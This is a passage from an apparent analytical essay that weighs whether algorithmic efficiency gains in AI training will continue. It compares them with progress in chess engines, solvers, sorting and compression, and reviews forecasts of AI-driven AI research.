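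Recent data show no sign that the floor is close. Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. These are released models of different sizes, so the figures reflect more computation as well as gains in efficiency. Still, a curve that was flattening against a floor should not suddenly steepen. Anyone who took the slow decline for saturation in 2025 would have made the same mistake as someone judging chess engines in January 2020.

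### Easy gains and rising effort

A second argument is that developers have already made the easy improvements. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers can happen only once, and the ablation experiments show that most other changes save little compute and overlap with each other. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new designs.

That would make progress irregular but would not end it. Gundlach and colleagues identified two large scale-dependent changes between 2012 and 2023. If such changes arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one more within five years is about 60 percent. Two changes are too few to estimate a rate confidently, and the second contributed far less than the first. But the record looks more like that of integer programming, which had a tenfold jump in 1998, than like a series of gains shrinking steadily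 towards zero.

Growing research effort may have hidden how quickly ideas were becoming harder to find. The number of people publishing on computer vision doubled roughly every 13 months while efficiency doubled every nine months. Hernandez and Brown note that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Neither the number of researchers nor investment can grow at such rates for long, and progress would probably slow when that growth slowed, even if much more efficiency improvement were still possible.

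AI systems may be able to supply the missing effort. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration. The 80 percent figure is a substantially uncertain judgement, and a year is a short time in which to notice diminishing returns. But none of the older fields had a comparable source of effort until 2026. The one that arrived then broke several long standstills within weeks, although it failed on most of the problems it was given.

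The youth of the field is a weaker reason for optimism, because age alone is a poor guide to how far a field is from its limit. Deep learning's efficiency record covers about 14 years, and chess engines were still improving after more than fifty. But comparison sorting reached its best possible growth rate in 1945, when electronic computing had barely begun, while matrix multiplication did not reach its best possible rate until 2026.

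### Changing tasks

Machine learning developers seldom work on one task long enough to exhaust it. Hernandez and Brown report that systems took 15 years to match people on MNIST, a test of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE, a language test. Researchers then moved on to harder tests. Improvement on any one test may therefore level off while the field keeps advancing, as happened with old sets of SAT problems.

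New kinds of training have a similar effect. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems, and pretraining loss doesn't measure the resulting improvement. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

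The closest parallel to reasoning models is the neural network that Stockfish's developers added in 2020, after gains from handcrafted evaluation had begun to shrink. But not all of a reasoning model's gains are strictly algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, but they add that reasoning models cost considerably more to run, so a user who pays for each answer may gain less than that estimate suggests.

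### Whether solvers are a fair comparison

Even if all these parallels hold, solvers and learning systems may be too different to compare. A sorting program has to give the exact answer to a precisely defined problem. Hernandez and Brown point out that deep learning finds approximate answers and has no clear measure of how hard a problem is, so the usual analysis of growth rates is impractical. A language model also has to do thousands of different tasks, and a better method for one may not help with the rest.

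The objection applies strongly to sorting, matrix multiplication and Fourier transforms, because their firm limits come from exact mathematical definitions, which language models lack. It applies much less to chess and compression. Like a language model, Stockfish looks for a good answer instead of a provably correct one, and it now evaluates positions with a trained neural network. Compressing text is nearly the same task as pretraining. Compression has become harder and harder to improve, but this trend may not apply to pretraining, because the Hutter Prize restricts its programs to one gigabyte of text and a single processor core, and AI developers face no such restrictions.

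An index that combines many benchmarks averages over separate skills, just as a solver's overall speed averages over separate formulas. The index could therefore grow smoothly even if many of those skills improve in jumps.

### How forecasters use the histories

Forecasters have mostly borrowed rates of progress from other fields and paid less attention to how those rates changed over time. Ho and colleagues compared language models with linear programming, SAT solving and several other fields, where better algorithms often had the same effect as doubling the available computing power every one to two years. Language models improved faster. Hernandez and Brown suggested that problems that attract enough investment might have an algorithmic counterpart to Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips. Progress in mixed-integer programming, one of their main examples, later slowed,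 which shows that extending such a rate is risky.

Other forecasts use the relationship between research effort and progress. In a 2025 essay, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on Epoch AI's estimates of r to argue that AI systems doing AI research could plausibly set off accelerating software progress. This approach accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, so it makes better use of evidence from the older fields than a simple growth rate does. But estimates of r depend heavily on how researchers measure effort, as those for chess and SAT solvers showed, and a past value may not hold near a limit.

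Some forecasts leave out the older fields. Gundlach and colleagues criticise the AI 2027 scenario and an economic model called GATE for assuming smooth exponential gains in training efficiency at any level of computation. Mowshowitz extrapolates from METR's recent findings and concludes that AI research might be largely automated in less than a year, while acknowledging that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Relying on recent AI data avoids doubtful comparisons with sorting or chess, but it gives no evidence of how often fast trends have ended.

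Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. The proofs of autumn 2026 make such a burst more believable, since they show that AI can find algorithms with much better growth rates for problems that people had studied for decades. But they are a poor guide to its practical value, because nearly all the resulting algorithms are too slow at any realistic size. To speed up AI development, a new training method would have to outperform existing ones at sizes developers can afford to run, as neural network evaluation did in chess.
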